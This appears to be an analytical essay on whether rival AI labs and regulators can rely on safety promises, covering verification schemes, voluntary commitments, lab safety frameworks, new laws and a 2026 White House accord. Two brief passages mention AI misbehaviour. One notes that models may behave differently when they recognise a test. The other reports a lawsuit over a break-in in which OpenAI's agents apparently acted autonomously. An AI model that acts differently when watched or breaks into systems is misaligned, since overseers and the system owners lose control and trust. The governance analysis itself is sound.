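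In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the Chinese objection. American institutions largely write the standards for judging American models, and Dong thinks access to Anthropic's Mythos followed political alliances more than safety records. To Beijing, such a system looks inseparable from the interests of the companies it assesses. Dong also acknowledges that a safety pledge, however sincere, offers Washington little reassurance if no outsider can verify it.

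Dong argues for building verification before trust. During the Cold War, the superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. For AI, Dong proposes tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of what models do, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a single certificate would soon mean little, and Dong says verification "must be continuous, independent and jointly designed".

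The demand for joint design is the most useful part of this argument. If American labs wrote the test alone, a Chinese lab could suspect that it favoured American models or collected the Chinese lab's secrets, and a failure would prove little to Beijing. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, shows how joint design can work. The observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors beforehand, or supply the aircraft itself, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains. A Chinese lab could similarly examine an inspector's software before letting it run, as long as the inspector could confirm that nobody had altered it.

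Bucknall and colleagues also ask which kinds of safety research rivals can share without helping each other too much. They consider four dangers:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help one side catch up with the other.
- It might expose secrets.
- It might give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests, even though neither side would have shared a weapon design. Cooperating on tests for dangerous abilities is more delicate, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information about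 how to build one.

Two rival labs could start by agreeing on how to record a safety test, what a log must contain and how an inspector can sample it. They could do this without handing over a model, but neither would know whether the other had been careful until someone used the method on real records.

American labs already have an advantage in checking how their Chinese rivals' models behave. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so a competitor can download one and study it more closely than OpenAI could study Claude in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and don't offer their services in China. But even by testing every Chinese release, an American lab would learn little about the decisions behind the models, including which precautions their developers had skipped.

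## Which promises have rivals and regulators relied on?

Labs that can't inspect one another still know what the others have promised, and the leading labs have made many promises since 2023. A rival relies on a promise when it changes its own conduct because of it, such as by keeping a slow safety test after a competitor promises to run the same one. A regulator relies on a promise when it accepts the promise in place of a rule. Praise for a promise isn't evidence of reliance, because anyone can praise a promise without believing it.

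It is harder to tell whether copying a rival's policy counts as relying on it. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably influenced both. But customers, employees and governments were also asking for such documents, and a lab could copy Anthropic's policy without expecting Anthropic to keep its word.

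### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to protect the models' weights, to share information about risks, and to publicly report what their models could do.

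*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all 16 companies kept their commitments. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

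| Company | Share of indicators met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half got those points automatically because they made no models that generate either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

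A company with a low score may have kept its promises and published nothing about it, which is reasonable for some security measures. A high score is also hard to interpret, because the company might have done the same things without promising to. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Wang and colleagues trace much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, and some were so vague ("empowering trust and safety teams") that the researchers had to invent a standard for judging them.

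The Biden administration accepted the voluntary commitments in place of rules only briefly. Under their terms, the commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues, and in October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, while the commitments remained in place.

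### Seoul, and the missing reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more demanding promises, which twenty eventually signed. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

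Outsiders could easily check that last promise. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of them announced that year. The deadline seems to have helped. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published new or updated frameworks around the Paris summit.

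A rival that knew only that 12 of 20 signatories had kept this promise would be 60% confident that any one of them had, less than the two-thirds needed in the first version of the two-lab game. The labs closest to the frontier have a better record, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published something. But publishing a document was the easiest of their promises to keep, and nobody outside the labs can tell whether any lab has ever held a model back because of a Seoul threshold.

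Safety reports on individual models have sometimes come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a report. It had also missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework. This evidence is thin because it comes from cases that journalists and campaigners noticed, and nobody seems to have counted late reports systematically across the signatories.

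The frameworks promise less than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. Many companies write only that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate".

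G42 scored 90% for committing to yearly outside audits of its compliance, more than any frontier lab. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Anthropic scored 75% for promising outside reviews roughly once a year. These would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, which is close to what a rival worried about cut corners would want to know.

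*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews on the grounds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks.

### What labs' own rules assume about rivals

Labs rarely say publicly whether they trust one another, but their safety frameworks give some idea, because several include instructions for what to do if a competitor is careless.

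OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back that up.

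Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) classifies the clause as encouraging OpenAI to tolerate more danger.

Other labs have versions of the same idea. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model might not meet the threshold if a rival's were equally dangerous. Under its policy before 2026, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because it would be adding only a little risk.

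One sensible argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available from someone else, a lab that withholds it loses customers without making anyone much safer. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But the clauses could also make each lab's standard depend on the others', so that one lab's carelessness lowers the standard for all of them.

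OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the careless developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards have a strength from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 60. OpenAI could drop to 61. A rival with the same clause could not drop further in response, because OpenAI would still be stricter. But if a newcomer released a similar model at 20, the clause could let both labs drop to 21. Google DeepMind's clause, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, doesn't have this floor, so two labs with such clauses could keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

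The companies that wrote these rules had heard their rivals' Seoul pledges and still planned for the possibility that a rival would ignore them. The rules also give labs more reason to look for carelessness in their rivals than for care, since only a rival's carelessness lets them relax their own safeguards. But a lab that can prove its safeguards are strong removes a competitor's excuse for weakening its own. This may be the most practical use so far for evidence of a lab's care. No lab appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses.

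### Anthropic drops its pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest sign of how little one lab relied on the others. Until then, its policy had matched levels of capability with required safeguards. It had also committed the company to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Semafor quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

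OpenAI, Google and Meta had also promised, in Seoul, to stop if they couldn't control the risks, but Anthropic evidently didn't expect those promises to slow them down. It may have thought that they would break their promises, or that they had set their thresholds so high that they could race ahead without breaking their promises. Either way, Anthropic changed its own conduct because it could not count on its rivals.

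The change also made Anthropic's other promises harder to rely on. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic did explain the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. xAI, for instance, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

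Some of the measures that replaced the promise to pause are easier to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, outside review of them, and a published safety roadmap. Anthropic (2026) said the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Rivals could never have seen how close Anthropic had come to a pause. They can see whether a risk report appeared and read what METR thought of it, though a report restrains a company much less than a pause does.

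The new policy also has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. According to TIME's account of the February version, Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A competitor that proved it was doing more would, in principle, oblige Anthropic to catch up, whereas OpenAI's clause only allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. There is no public example of a rival prompting Anthropic to catch up yet, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether its efforts matched.

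### Promises that became law

California, New York and the European Union have each taken something the labs were already promising and attached a penalty to it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise that became a duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any major change within 30 days | Much the same | Write a framework, follow it, and send the regulator a safety report before releasing a model |
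| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | Not compulsory, but a lab must disclose how far it used outside assessors | Not compulsory, but a new state office will oversee developers | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with some exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
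| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

For a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But California's law, SB 53, may be more useful to a rival because it requires labs to publish their frameworks. Under the European code, the most detailed safety reports go to the EU's AI Office and not to competitors. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large lab is following its framework. A chief executive who says "we have kept to our safety policy" therefore takes a small legal risk, which makes the statement slightly more believable than it would have been in 2025.

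SB 53 lets each lab write the promises it can be fined for breaking, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is highly capable in any of the main risk categories, but that requirement appears in a table entry about models that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant only models that met both conditions. With wording like this, a regulator would have trouble winning the case, and a rival would have trouble deciding whether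 OpenAI had cut a corner.

The European code leaves a lab less freedom to choose its promises. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers, saying it would deal with persuasion risks in other ways. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the code requires signatories to assess. The regulator seems to have obtained a commitment that OpenAI had stopped making on its own. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the Act.

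Neither California nor the EU appears to have announced a fine against a frontier lab for breaking these rules, and New York's law isn't in force, so there is little enforcement to judge the rules by. Private plaintiffs have moved faster. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a California computer-crime law, but they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

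### The White House accord

The US federal government has gone the other way and accepted promises instead of making rules. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text fits on one page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

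- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

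The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

The accord gave no dates, but Stan reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is softer, as each company "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

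Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even a basic audit takes weeks, so an auditor hired on New Year's Eve might have nothing to report when the board committee meets. The auditor might also have to start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Since the auditor reports to the board, a rival may never learn the result.

*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that a company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequences. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. Alex Pascal of Harvard's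 Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race's dynamics would reduce the danger.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported on emails showing that OpenAI's executives had pushed for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the tests went ahead without proper security checks. In Duball's summary, the company ignored employees who had raised concerns. If the report is accurate, OpenAI cut corners, and the internal team the accord calls for might have caught it. But outsiders learned about it from leaked emails, and the accord wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell them.

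Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. With Congress deadlocked, the realistic alternative in September may have been no federal measure. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

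Wildeford's general case for voluntary commitments, made in 2025, gives the accord some further support. Airlines adopted many safety practices before regulators required them, and the trial period showed which ones worked. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent also look at what similar companies do. If only one of the six lacks an outside auditor by January, it could struggle to defend itself after an accident. Wildeford was less hopeful about relying on this process for AI, because the technology may move too fast and a first disaster could be too large to learn from.

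The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for checking compliance, by providing for an auditor, a board committee and dates. On 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. A company that cannot name one will have publicly broken a specific promise, although it will face no penalty.

### Ranking the promises

The table ranks the main kinds of promise by how reasonable it would be for a rival to act on them. For each kind, there is little evidence about whether rivals have done so. No lab appears to have said that it kept a precaution because it believed a competitor's promise, and when Anthropic put off a training run in November, OpenAI announced no matching delay. Regulators' choices are easier to see, and they don't follow the ranking. The White House accord is the promise that most clearly took the place of a rule, and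 it has no penalty for breaking it.

| Promise | How specific is it? | Who checks it? | Cost of breaking it | Observed reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework and model reports under the EU code | Fairly, though labs set many of their own thresholds | The AI Office and, for some models, outside evaluators | Up to 3% of turnover | The EU accepts the code as a way to comply with its law; nothing known about rivals |
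| Access for embedded evaluators | Fairly | The evaluators | Bad publicity | Altman said OpenAI would match it; thin evidence, since it is one statement |
| Framework published under SB 53 | As specific as the lab chooses | The state, with no compulsory outside review | Up to $1 million per violation | California built its law on labs' own promises; nothing known about rivals |
| White House accord | The dates are specific, but the standards are not | An auditor the company hires | No stated penalty | The federal government accepts it in place of rules; too early to judge rivals |
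| Anthropic's pledge to pause, until February 2026 | Fairly | Mostly Anthropic | Lost trust | Rivals published similar frameworks, but may only have been copying |
| Seoul commitments | Only the promise to publish a framework | Anyone can see whether a framework exists | Bad publicity | Very little; several labs planned for rivals to be careless |
| 2023 White House commitments | Mostly vague | Nobody officially | None | The Biden administration, for about three months |
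| A share of computing power, such as OpenAI's 20% for Superalignment | Vague | Nobody | Bad publicity | None known |
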